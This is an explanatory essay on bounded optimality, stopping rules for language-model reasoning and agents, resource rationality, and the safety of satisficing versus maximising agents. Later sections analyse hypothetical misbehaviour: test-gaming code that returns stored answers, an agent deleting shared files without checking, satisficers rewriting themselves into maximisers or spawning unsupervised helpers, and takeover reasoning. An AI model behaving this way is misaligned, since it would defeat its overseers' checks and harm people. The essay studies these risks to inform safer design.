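where L is the number of tokens in this attempt, L_max and L_min are the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same problem, and λ sets the size of the bonus. If three correct attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn the full bonus, half of it and nothing. The controller therefore can't gain by cutting the reasoning short and getting the answer wrong.

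With the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points and the number of tokens fell by 53.3%. The same controller worked on Qwen3-14B, which was not used in its training, raising accuracy by 2.9 points with 50.3% fewer tokens. On a model with 32 billion parameters, it saved 45.6% of the tokens, but accuracy was about the same (62.1% with the controller and 62.3% without it). The reward counts only the tokens that the reasoning model writes, not the computation the controller uses to read them. That computation is small compared with what a very large model uses, but less so compared with what a seven-billion-parameter model uses.

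### When another revision pays

A model can also improve a finished answer by revising it. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) treats deciding when to stop revising as a classical stopping problem. A model writes a program, and a test suite scores the program between 0 and 1 for correctness, speed and memory use. The model receives the score and revises the program. The software keeps the best version so far, and each revision costs a fixed amount of money.

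Their rule is to stop as soon as the best score reaches a threshold, which is the same in every round. It is optimal if the expected score after a revision never falls as the current score rises, and the expected improvement never grows. The threshold is the score x at which one more revision would only just pay for itself:

β × (expected improvement from x) = c,

where β is the value of a perfect score and c the cost of a revision. Suppose a revision closes a quarter of the remaining gap to a perfect score on average, and costs one cent. If a perfect score is worth a dollar, the threshold is 0.96. If it is worth ten cents, the threshold is 0.6.

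Looking one round ahead is enough here, because the best score can't fall and the expected improvement can't grow. The threshold is the kind of aspiration level that an optimal stopping calculation produces.

Hammar and colleagues estimated the improvement curves of three inexpensive commercial models on 50 programming tasks and tested the threshold rule on 50 others. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four of ten rounds. The rule gave a higher value after costs than fixed numbers of rounds or an earlier adaptive rule, for every model and every β they tried.

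### Directing a long agent run

An agent working for hours faces more choices than whether to revise once more. It might repair an earlier attempt, check part of it, start afresh or submit. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a system for such runs, the Meta-Reasoning Agent, which separates a controller from the workers that do the task. Both use the same kind of language model. The controller repeats four stages:

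1. It updates a short written account of what the run has established.
2. It proposes several things to do next, without seeing the remaining budget.
3. It judges which proposal is worth its cost.
4. It sends workers their instructions and the earlier results they need, or stops and submits an answer.

The third stage is a judgement in words rather than a calculation. Every language model call counts towards the budget, including those the controller makes.

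The largest test was ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The scores are the percentage of hidden tests passed with 1,200 model calls allowed. Direct control uses the same workers but makes each decision in a single step from the full history of the run:

| System | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Reasoning Agent | 71.5 | 67.2 |
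| Direct control | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| The developer's own coding agent (Codex or Claude Code) | 58.0 | 65.5 |

These gains are in accuracy, not efficiency. With GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after using about 18% of its allowance, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of it, about five times as many calls. Dahal and colleagues draw no conclusions about tokens because calls differ greatly in length. Stopping too early was only part of the problem, since with Opus 4.8, direct control doubled its calls as the allowance grew but gained less than three points.

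The extra deliberation can also make results worse. With only 400 calls allowed, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6% with Opus 4.8, compared with 62.7% for direct control. It also did worse on a set of chess problems. In the runs Dahal and colleagues looked at, more checking had apparently unsettled answers that were already correct.

### Which classical assumptions hold

The assumption that cost can be measured holds well. Developers can count tokens, calls and cents exactly, and the cost per revision was nearly constant in Hammar and colleagues' data. Predicting a task's cost beforehand is harder, as the poor allotments in TRIAGE show.

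On average, each extra reasoning step or round of revision improves the answer less than the one before. This pattern is less dependable in a single run, where further reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Keeping the best answer so far protects against this only if there is some way to tell which answer is best.

That recognition is the weak point because it depends on measuring the quality of the current answer. Hansen and Zilberstein's monitors already needed such a measure, and language models have increased the need without making the measure easier to obtain. Hammar and colleagues measure quality with a test suite. De Sabbata and colleagues and Wen and colleagues use correct answers in training, then rely on the learned behaviour carrying over to new problems. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote olympiad proofs for Dahal and colleagues, a worker's stated confidence ranked a correct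 proof above an incorrect one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time, so a separate assessment can help a lot, but the advantage was smaller with other models and nearly absent in one test.

An experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, separates estimating a benefit from weighing it against a price. A learner predicts labels that seem to follow a simple rule, with a few exceptions. It can pay to consider a richer kind of rule. If p is the probability that the richer rule is needed, paying now instead of never is worth roughly

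H × (pΔ − (1 − p)δ) − c,

where H is the number of rounds left, Δ the loss per round from wrongly keeping the simple rule, δ the loss per round from wrongly switching, and c the price. With p = 0.7, Δ = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and a price of 2, paying is a mistake with 10 rounds left and correct with 30. The evidence is the same in both cases.

Language models with seven or eight billion parameters failed this test when they saw only the history. Their predictions changed as exceptions accumulated, but their decisions about whether to pay did not. When Li and colleagues told them the gain per round, three models weighed it correctly against the price and the number of rounds left, provided they could reason at length. Only one of these three finished its reasoning when given the history alone, and it did not estimate the gain. These models were better at calculating when to stop than at estimating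 the gain needed for that calculation, though larger models may do better.

### Shorter reasoning is not safer reasoning

These studies measured correct answers, points, tokens or money. None measured whether a model caused less harm, so their results are evidence only about efficiency and capability.

A reward for brevity could remove useful caution. In Gray Swan's test with the shared file store, an agent that first finds out who is using each file writes more tokens. If the grader checks only free space, a reward like MetaCtrl's would favour an agent that deletes files without checking.

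The threshold for revising code has a similar gap. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers could earn a perfect score, and under the rule the model would stop revising and accept it. A lower threshold gives the model fewer rounds to find such a trick, but doesn't help if the first draft already contains it.

Better control over computation does not necessarily reduce it. The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher on ProgramBench partly because it kept working where direct control stopped. An agent with a harmful objective would pursue it more persistently with the same controller.

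## What did the bounded optimality programme prove, and what became of it?

The bounded optimality programme proved that a designer can construct the best program for some very simple machines. It also proved that one general program can do as well as the specialised ones if run on a machine about four times as fast. Bounded optimality did not become AI's working foundation. It had more influence on cognitive science, and in 2026 some AI researchers took up related ideas for agents built on language models.

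### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian compared four standards that a designer could set for an agent. Two of these were perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant, and calculative rationality, which requires the right action eventually.

Metalevel rationality is a standard for an agent's deliberation as well as its actions. I. J. Good called it type II rationality in 1971 and defined it as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". To meet this standard, a chess program with one minute per move must examine whichever sequence of positions leads to the best move, out of all the sequences it could finish in that minute. But working out which sequence that is may take far longer than a minute. If the program instead uses a rough rule to choose what to examine, as most metareasoning programs do, it falls short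 of the standard, because for some moves a different sequence would have been better.

A rough rule makes sense once the designer considers every move the program will have to choose. A program that picks slightly poor sequences in a millisecond may win more games than one that picks perfect sequences too late. Bounded optimality therefore judges a whole program by its average results over everything it will face. It coincides with metalevel rationality when the agent is built for a single decision in a single situation.

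The formal definition starts with an agent function f, which specifies the agent's action at each instant for every possible history of observations. (The action may be to do nothing while the agent is still computing.) Running f in an environment produces a history of events, and a utility function gives that history a score. V(f, E) is the average score over a set of environments E, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function

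f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f,

where argmax means the option with the highest value. A bounded-optimal agent running on a machine M has the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

The first definition ignores the machine and usually picks out a function that no program on the machine can produce. The second always has a solution because the machine can hold only a finite number of programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess.

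Limits on programs can also change what rational agents do. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off cooperating. If two players with no computational limits know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to betray each other in every round. But if the players are simple machines with limited memory, and their number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an equilibrium exists in which they cooperate nearly all the time.

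### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian needed a machine simple enough that they could prove a particular program was optimal. Their example was a mail sorter, which scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has a set of rules for reading postcodes, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its answer.

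A program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order on each letter. When time is up or the list ends, the machine acts on the answer from the best rule that has finished. Each letter is a separate problem, so the program with the highest expected reward on one letter also has the highest on the whole stream.

Their worked example has three rules:

- quick: quality 0.2, running time 2 seconds
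- medium: quality 0.5, running time 5 seconds
- slow: quality 0.7, running time 7 seconds

If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the best rule that can finish in time. That is the medium rule for a 6-second deadline and the slow rule for an 8-second one. Running other rules as well would gain nothing, because the machine acts only on the best answer.

A single rule is also best if there is no deadline but each second lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount. The designer then picks the rule with the highest quality after subtracting this loss. At 0.05 per second, the slow rule is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the medium rule and 0.10 for the quick one.

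An uncertain deadline can make it worth running several rules. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds, and a signal announces it so that the machine can act at once. If the program contains all three rules, the quick one finishes after 2 seconds, the medium one after 7 and the slow one after 14. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, when the machine has only the quick answer. It falls after 7 seconds 30% of the time, when the machine has the medium answer. The slow rule never finishes. The value of the program is therefore

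0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The same calculation for other programs gives:

| Program | Rules finish after | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 s | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 s | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 s | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 2 s, 7 s | 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2 s, 9 s | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.25 |

The full sequence is therefore one of several equally good programs, and the medium rule alone does just as well. Running the quick rule first gives the machine something to act on while the medium rule runs, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It also delays the medium answer by 2 seconds, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the quick rule took only 1 second, the gain would outweigh the loss, and running it before the medium rule would be worth 0.30.

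With many rules, the designer cannot try every list. But the designer needs to consider only lists that run the rules in order of increasing quality, because at least one of them is always optimal. If a worse rule follows a better one, the machine never uses the worse rule's answer, so removing that rule only brings later answers forward. With 40 rules, this still leaves about a trillion lists, but dynamic programming finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. For 40 rules that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, n²L is about 1.3 million. The method is even faster for some common patterns of deadlines. For arbitrary patterns, John Binder showed that any algorithm that can only look up one probability at a time may need exponentially many lookups.

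Russell and Subramanian tested the method in a simulation with 40 such networks. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 93% after three. Without extra hardware, the best program did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, the rate at which both did best. It did nearly as well when arrival times varied widely as when they were regular.

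They then dropped the assumption that the designer knows the rules and their qualities beforehand. Suppose a learning algorithm finds rules that are within ε of the best for their running times, and estimates their qualities to within e. With high probability, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2e. The error e counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen program and underrate a better one. The result assumes that the letters the program handles in use resemble the ones in training.

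### One program for every deadline

A program that is strictly optimal for one machine may no longer be optimal after a small change to the machine's processor. Ordinary algorithms have the same problem, so computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when comparing running times. They consider a sorting method that takes n log n steps better than one that takes n², but they don't consider halving the time per step a real advance.

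Russell and Subramanian carried this tolerance over to agents. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E).

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V\* is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n. The program does at least as well as any rival in the worst case if its machine is faster than the rival's by a fixed factor. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs control how long they run. The ordinary notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case in which only correct answers count and earlier ones are worth more.

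This weaker standard allows a universal program, which works for any deadline or penalty for delay. It uses the doubling construction that makes contract algorithms interruptible. The designer finds the best program for a known deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the machine runs them one after another. None of the three rules above finishes in 1 second, the quick rule is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow rule for 8. The universal program therefore begins by running the quick rule twice and then the slow rule once.

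On a machine four times as fast, the universal program has the quick answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow answer after 2.75. On the original machine, a bounded-optimal program that runs the quick and medium rules has their answers after 2 and 7 seconds. At every moment, the universal program's answer is at least as good. With a deadline anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds, the universal program is worth 0.55 on average, compared with 0.25 for the bounded-optimal program.

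Much of that advantage comes from the faster hardware. A program designed for the fast machine and this range of deadlines would be worth 0.58, so the universal program loses only about 0.03 because it isn't designed for those deadlines.

The universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can run until the signal arrives. If every second of delay instead reduces the value of the result, there is no signal, and a program that kept starting longer computations would eventually lose more value to delay than it gained from the extra computation.

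Theorem 9 solves this with an aspiration level, which is the quality that the best program for the given time penalty would have reached when it acts. The designer calculates this number and gives it to the universal program, which stops as soon as it has an answer at least that good. In the example with a penalty of 0.05 per second, the best program on the original machine is the slow rule, so the aspiration level is 0.7. The universal program reaches it after 2.75 seconds on the fast machine and scores 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.56. The doubling construction guarantees that it will never stop later than the specialised program would have.

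This is satisficing in Simon's sense, but the aspiration level now comes from an optimisation. Russell and Subramanian had criticised earlier work for calculating optimal aspiration levels without allowing the agent's design to change. In their theorem, the level is the only information a general design needs about its particular task. Supplying it requires knowing how well the best specialised program would do, which is easy with three rules but may be as hard as finding the program itself for a realistic agent. As in Simon's house sale, the search ends once a result meets the aspiration level, and that result may exceed it.

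### Why the theorems do not limit harm

Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function in these theorems as external to the agent and as defining the designer's problem. The proofs identify the best program for that function, whatever it rewards.

The mail sorter's program can depend heavily on the value its utility function gives a rejected letter. A correctly sorted letter scores 1, a misread one scores 0, and one sent to the reject bin scores somewhere in between. Suppose a clerk reads the rejected letters by hand, and the postal service prefers the clerk to any network that is less than 90% accurate. A rejected letter should then score 0.9, and the algorithm leaves the one-second and two-second networks out of the program.

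If the designer forgets about the clerk and gives rejected letters 0 points, nothing in the utility function leads the same algorithm to leave those networks out. When letters arrive quickly, the machine may dispatch them using the one-second network's answer, which is wrong 41% of the time. Each program is bounded-optimal for its own utility function, and the proof of optimality doesn't reveal that one of those functions contains a mistake.

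A faster machine can score at least as well on a flawed goal as a slower one. It can reproduce the slower machine's behaviour by running the same program and pausing wherever the slower machine would still be computing.

There is no such guarantee for what the designers really want. The courier's bounded-optimal program may be a short list of street routes on a slow chip, but on a faster one it may be a program that throws the parcel over the fence to save a minute.

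Faster hardware can also reduce harm. The careless mail sorter would misread fewer letters on a faster machine because it could use larger networks, and its score still rewards the correct sorting that the postal service wants. The effect of faster hardware depends on whether it enables behaviour that the score values incorrectly.

A bounded-optimal program may also be hard to inspect. It need not represent the utility function, so a reader of the code might find only a list of rules and no stated goal. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane". They agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who studied how a philosophy department admits doctoral students and concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

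Russell later recalled that in 1994 he had no clear idea why people might fail to control AI systems. By 2017 his answer was the one Norbert Wiener had given in 1960, that an extremely competent machine may achieve its objective in a way people never wanted. Bounded optimality is a theory of that competence, while Russell's later work on safety drops the assumption that the designer can state the objective correctly.

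### From machines to minds

Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable, that designers can prove some programs have it, and that AI can usefully be described as the study of it. They called the first claim uncontroversial and devoted the paper to the second. They wrote that the third "may, or may not, stand the test of time". They had built only very simple agents, and expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve in more complex ones.

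In 2016 Russell still considered bounded optimality closer to the ordinary notion of intelligence than plain rational agency, and better at connecting theory with practice. In the 2017 interview, he said that bounded optimality and rational metareasoning were the two contributions from that period he was proudest of. He also noted that many people were by then using bounded optimality to reinterpret evidence of human irrationality.

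This use grew out of rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson introduced around 1990. A researcher using it asks what behaviour would be best for a person's goals and surroundings, then checks whether people behave that way. Anderson's procedure included a step for the limits of the mind, but later researchers often skipped it. Resource rationality includes those limits from the start. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Falk Lieder and Griffiths present the rational use of limited resources as the principle that unites several lines of research on the mind.

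Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, draws directly on Russell and Subramanian's definition and replaces the machine with a brain. The resource-rational heuristic is

h\* = argmax (E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental effort]), over all heuristics h that the brain can run,

where E[…] is an expected value. The cost is what the person could have achieved by using the same time and attention for something else.

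The formula offers an explanation of anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates too close to a number they have just seen. In Lieder's model, a person starts from that number and adjusts the estimate step by step. After enough steps the starting number no longer matters, but each step takes time, so it is often best to stop before then. The model predicts that the bias will grow as the penalty for taking time increases and shrink as the penalty for mistakes increases, and both effects appeared in two experiments.

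Another example is people's habit of overestimating how often extreme events happen. Someone who can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding should favour the important ones. According to Lieder, the best policy imagines an outcome o as if its probability were proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|,

where p is its true probability, u its utility and ū the average utility of past events. Suppose an outing is pleasant 99% of the time, with a utility of 1, and disastrous 1% of the time, with a utility of −99. The average is 0, and the two products are both 0.99. The person should therefore imagine the disaster half the time, then correct for having done so. With only a few imagined outcomes the correction is imperfect, and some exaggeration remains.

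Lieder and colleagues also automated the search for good heuristics, in work closely related to the learned metareasoning policies of Callaway and colleagues. In a task with several gambles, their algorithm discovered a satisficing rule: check each gamble's payoff in its most likely outcome, and take the first gamble that pays about 16 cents or more. The highest possible payoff was 25 cents, and each check cost the equivalent of 1 cent. An experiment then showed that people often use this rule when it is the best one. But overall, people's decisions in such tasks were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

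Russell touched on a weakness in these explanations: "If you make enough assumptions", human mistakes turn out to be consequences of a well-designed program. When a prediction fails, a researcher can revise the assumed limits of the mind until the theory fits. Researchers can avoid this by testing the limits separately, as in the experiments reported in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*. People facing a complex set of choices worked through them in stages and sometimes went back to reconsider an earlier choice. A further experiment confirmed that people perform worse when they process several possibilities at once, which is one reason to work in stages.

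AI researchers took part in this work too. In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) argued that AI, cognitive science and neuroscience were coming back together after decades of growing apart. The three fields shared a view of intelligence as the search for decisions with high expected utility, taking into account the time and other resources that computation uses. Horvitz had used the term "bounded optimality" as early as 1987.

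*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that some proposals for aligning AI with human wishes use resource rationality because people have limited cognitive abilities and may not have consistent preferences. These proposals use the theory to model people's limits, not to limit the AI. A system that treats every choice as a considered preference would conclude that a hurried shopper who took the first acceptable jam likes it best. A system with a model of satisficing could avoid that mistake.

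Some versions of resource rationality resemble a limit on the agent's behaviour. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes models in which the agent trades utility against the effort of deliberation or against departing from a default policy. A penalty for departing from the default acts like a soft limit on which actions the agent selects, because an unusual action must offer more utility to be worthwhile. These models use the penalty to represent mental effort, so nothing ensures that the default is safe.

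### Who finds the best program?

Bounded optimality spares the agent an impossible calculation, but someone or something still has to find the program it should run. Supporters of resource rationality often say that evolution has already found good ways of deciding, so people do not have to search for them. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argued that this only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution.

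Rich and colleagues described evolution's task as a search for a way of choosing actions that reaches a minimum average quality without exceeding a limit on resources. They proved by reduction that this search is NP-hard. To see how reduction works, suppose we could easily translate every scheduling problem into a map-colouring puzzle, and the coloured map back into a schedule. If colouring maps were always easy, scheduling would be easy too, so map colouring must be hard because scheduling is known to be hard. Rich and colleagues translated a known hard problem into the search for a resource-rational mind in the same way.

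Asking for "good enough" does not help, because the proof covers low standards as well as high ones. It is easy to specify an agent that maximises utility perfectly. A short program can try every action in every possible situation and pick the best, but it would take far too long to run. The work has to be done either in designing an efficient agent or in running an inefficient one.

An engineer searching for a bounded-optimal program faces much the same problem as evolution, but the hardness concerns the worst case. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, yet engineers still train useful networks. Intractability explains why nobody can prove that a large agent is bounded-optimal, but it doesn't explain well why researchers did not adopt bounded optimality as a goal.

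A better explanation is that the definition sets a goal but gives no general method for reaching it. The theorems apply to lists of separate rules with known running times. They help little in designing a program whose parts share information, or one that plans over many steps. Russell and Subramanian listed some of the gaps themselves. An agent that learns from experience may have no stable best program, because it has to keep rewriting itself as its situation changes. What it learns may also change the problems it faces later, which breaks the assumption that it faces similar problems in training and in use.

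Engineers had also found a practical substitute. When they train a network of fixed size and keep the version with the best results, they are searching among programs that a given machine can run, much as the definition of bounded optimality requires. Russell and Subramanian had expected learning to play a large part in finding good designs. But developers can do all this without the definition, and they can't use it to tell when they have found the best program. The lack of a method and the availability of this substitute seem to me the main reasons that bounded optimality described good engineering without becoming a tool for it.

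### A return in agent software

The problem of how to use limited computation has come back with language models. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) treats their longer reasoning as a form of resource rationality, and *R³-Bench* (2026) uses the same idea to evaluate models that must share a budget among several tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over every computable environment and ignores the cost of its own computation. The paper instead measures how much extra information an agent needs to reach a given standard of performance within a fixed amount of work. It cites bounded optimality as earlier research on choosing computations.

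Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes bounded rationality as a foundation for agent software. Operating systems are built around the process, a running program whose instructions exist before it starts. An agent built on a language model works out its course of action as it runs, and must decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on each decision and how much risk to accept. Foster therefore suggests judging its decisions by the information, time and resources it had when it made them.

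Foster's proposal builds on Simon and does not cite Russell and Subramanian. Their theorems would be difficult to apply here anyway, because calculating which program is best on average requires a list of possible environments with probabilities. Foster's agents work in settings that nobody has fully described in advance. Foster instead suggests a satisficing test, under which an agent is correct if its results exceed a threshold that takes its resources into account. The formal theory for this test does not exist yet, and Foster lists it as a medium-term task.

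For safety, Foster relies on a different mechanism. Designers specify a safety envelope, a set of acceptable states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goal. Checking every plan a language model might produce may be impossible, so a small trusted program outside the model blocks forbidden actions. Suppose an agent managing a company's cloud servers reacts to a fault by renting more and more machines. A separate program that controls the budget can refuse the next rental, even if the agent has calculated that it is worthwhile. This protection does not depend on how well the agent reasons or how long it thinks, but it covers only the dangers the designers thought to forbid.

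## Is an agent that aims only for good enough safer than a maximiser?

An agent that aims only for good enough can be safer than a maximiser because it gains nothing by going beyond its target. But the target does not restrict how the agent reaches it, and some designs called satisficing still go to extremes.

The usual example is an AI that makes paperclips. If its utility is the number of paperclips, it has a reason to turn any material it can reach into more of them, including material that people need. A satisficer whose goal is met at ten paperclips has no reason to make a trillion. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, acknowledges the appeal of such an agent but concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers.

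### Three designs with one name

In this debate, "satisficer" can mean at least three kinds of agent. Suppose each paperclip is worth 1 and the threshold is 9:

- A threshold agent accepts any action with an expected utility of at least 9.
- A capped agent maximises its expected utility, but paperclips after the ninth add nothing to that utility.
- A halting agent pursues paperclips until it has nine, then stops.

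Armstrong uses "satisficer" for the threshold agent, which is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because the expected number is then at least 0.9 × 10 = 9. He regards the capped agent as simply a maximiser with a bounded utility function. One commenter on the post uses "satisficer" for the halting agent instead.

Another commenter's gamble shows how much the definition matters. The agent can make nine paperclips for certain, or take a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise make none:

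| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 |
| The gamble | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An ordinary maximiser takes the gamble. The threshold agent accepts either option, so it may choose the gamble even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The capped agent takes the nine paperclips. The halting agent's choice depends on what "pursue" means. It gambles if it maximises the expected number of paperclips until it halts, but takes the certain option if it maximises its chance of getting nine.

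### Would a satisficer rewrite itself?

Armstrong's argument is about a threshold agent that can change its own program. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes a different one. For the same utility function U, therefore,

E[U if the agent is a maximiser] ≥ E[U if the agent is a satisficer].

Suppose the satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold. It could also become a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out that strategy or a better one. For an agent that can easily improve itself, rewriting may be the simpler route. (Armstrong makes an exception for worlds in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser.)

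This shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the agent, but an agent that already expects to reach its threshold has no need to do it. A commenter supplied an example where the change is necessary, and Armstrong added a reference to it in the post. Sally is a threshold agent with a threshold of 9, and she is about to enter a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, she can expect:

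- as a satisficer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximiser: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Only the maximiser meets the threshold, so Sally rewrites herself.

The example works only for a narrow range of thresholds. If Sally's threshold were 8.5 or lower, she could stay as she is, and if it were above 9, even a maximiser would fall short. It also requires Sally to make each decision separately. If she could choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips and would not need to change her program. Armstrong replied that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. This is true in the game show, where only one strategy reaches the threshold. When several strategies reach it, the satisficer can still pick one that a maximiser would reject.

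The argument doesn't apply to the capped agent. With a cap of 9, the game show is worth 8.5 to it whether it accepts the 9 paperclips or waits for the 10, so it would gain nothing by removing the cap. In the earlier gamble, removing the cap would make it worse off, because its uncapped successor would give up nine certain paperclips for a negligible chance of more. In the comments, Armstrong concluded that the remaining dispute was about words, because threshold agents tend to become maximisers and capped agents already are maximisers. But what an agent maximises matters a great deal for safety, and paperclips above the cap are worth nothing to a capped agent.

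Some agents would not turn themselves into maximisers. A commenter describes one that is satisfied only while the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. It would not become a maximiser, because a maximiser would soon push the number above 11. In 2017 Armstrong published other examples of agents that do not become maximisers, so the 2011 argument does not apply to every agent that can modify itself.

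### Everything above the threshold is allowed

A threshold agent accepts any option that meets its threshold, but has no rule for choosing among those options. A courier that accepts any expected journey of 35 minutes or less could go down the avenue or report a false gas leak so that the police clear the tunnel road. Armstrong came to treat this as a problem in its own right. The forum index *Satisficer* lists four posts by Armstrong from March and April 2015, one on satisficers' undefined behaviour and three on ways to define a better satisficer.

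This gap is smaller for Simon's satisficer, because it takes the first satisfactory option it finds. A courier that starts with yesterday's route will probably keep it, while one that generates plans at random might find the false gas leak first.

An agent that may choose any policy above the threshold can also waste utility. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an agent that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If policy X is worth 0.98 and policy Y is worth 0, the agent may follow Y up to 3% of the time and X the rest, since 0.95 / 0.98 is about 0.97. If Y were a complete failure of a power station's cooling system, few people would accept that risk.

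A satisficer may also accept a plan that builds a separate maximiser, without modifying itself. A commenter on Armstrong's post considers this the more realistic danger. The satisficer builds a helper to gather resources and stops supervising it after reaching its own target, but the helper keeps running. Even a helper that isn't a maximiser could do enormous damage if it followed a fixed routine of making paperclips and copies of itself.

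Arbital explains this weakness by distinguishing two properties. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of building agents that decide as it does. It is reflectively stable if it wants to keep its way of deciding and to build only agents that share it. A satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it will approve of building another satisficer but may equally approve of building a maximiser. The wiki article *Mild optimization* adds that the move to maximising can also happen in small steps inside a program. Wherever the agent has to pick from a list of good plans, adding a step that picks the best one is as easy as adding a step that picks any of them.

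An obvious fix is to require the agent to stay above its threshold in future. The reply in the comments on Armstrong's post was that the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its expected utility can't fall if it never receives new information. This would make the agent harmless in some jobs, but would be disastrous if it were monitoring a patient.

Designers could also set several thresholds, such as for delivery time, the condition of the parcel and pedestrian safety. A commenter suggests that an agent required to satisfy a good share of the hundreds of things people care about would struggle to find a plan that did so and still ruined the rest. That is plausible for concerns that tend to go together, since a plan that keeps pedestrians safe will probably keep cyclists safe too. But the thresholds would give little protection to anything unrelated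 to the concerns they cover.

### Never quite sure

The capped agent has a different problem, which Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises it, an agent that wants only ten paperclips will always value becoming surer that it has ten over doing nothing, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if there are at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. Raising its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to its expected utility, and going on to 99.999% adds another 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If the utility function doesn't penalise using resources, the agent has a reason to keep building sensors and spare paperclips for ever. *Mild optimization* states the problem more generally. If for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses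 a little more energy, the agent has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

A small penalty for using resources would end the checking. If each further check reduced the agent's utility by 0.0001, it would take the step to 99.99% and decline the next. The penalty has to cover everything that matters, though. An agent that ignored the harm its checks did to other people would still check too much. If the designer instead penalises every side effect, *Mild optimization* warns that the agent may work just as relentlessly to drive the side effects towards zero.

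A deadline is simpler. If the agent needs ten paperclips at six o'clock, nothing it does afterwards can change the result. It can still take extreme measures before six, but it has less time to gather resources. Asking for ten paperclips "as soon as possible" works less well, because an agent that suspects it has failed can always try again.

The most drastic ways of becoming certain may also be self-defeating. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail. Suppose the agent is 99.99% sure of its ten paperclips, and a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of failing, in which case people would destroy the paperclips. The attempt would lower the agent's chance of success to about 99%. This argument depends on people being able to resist, so it becomes weaker as the agent becomes more powerful.

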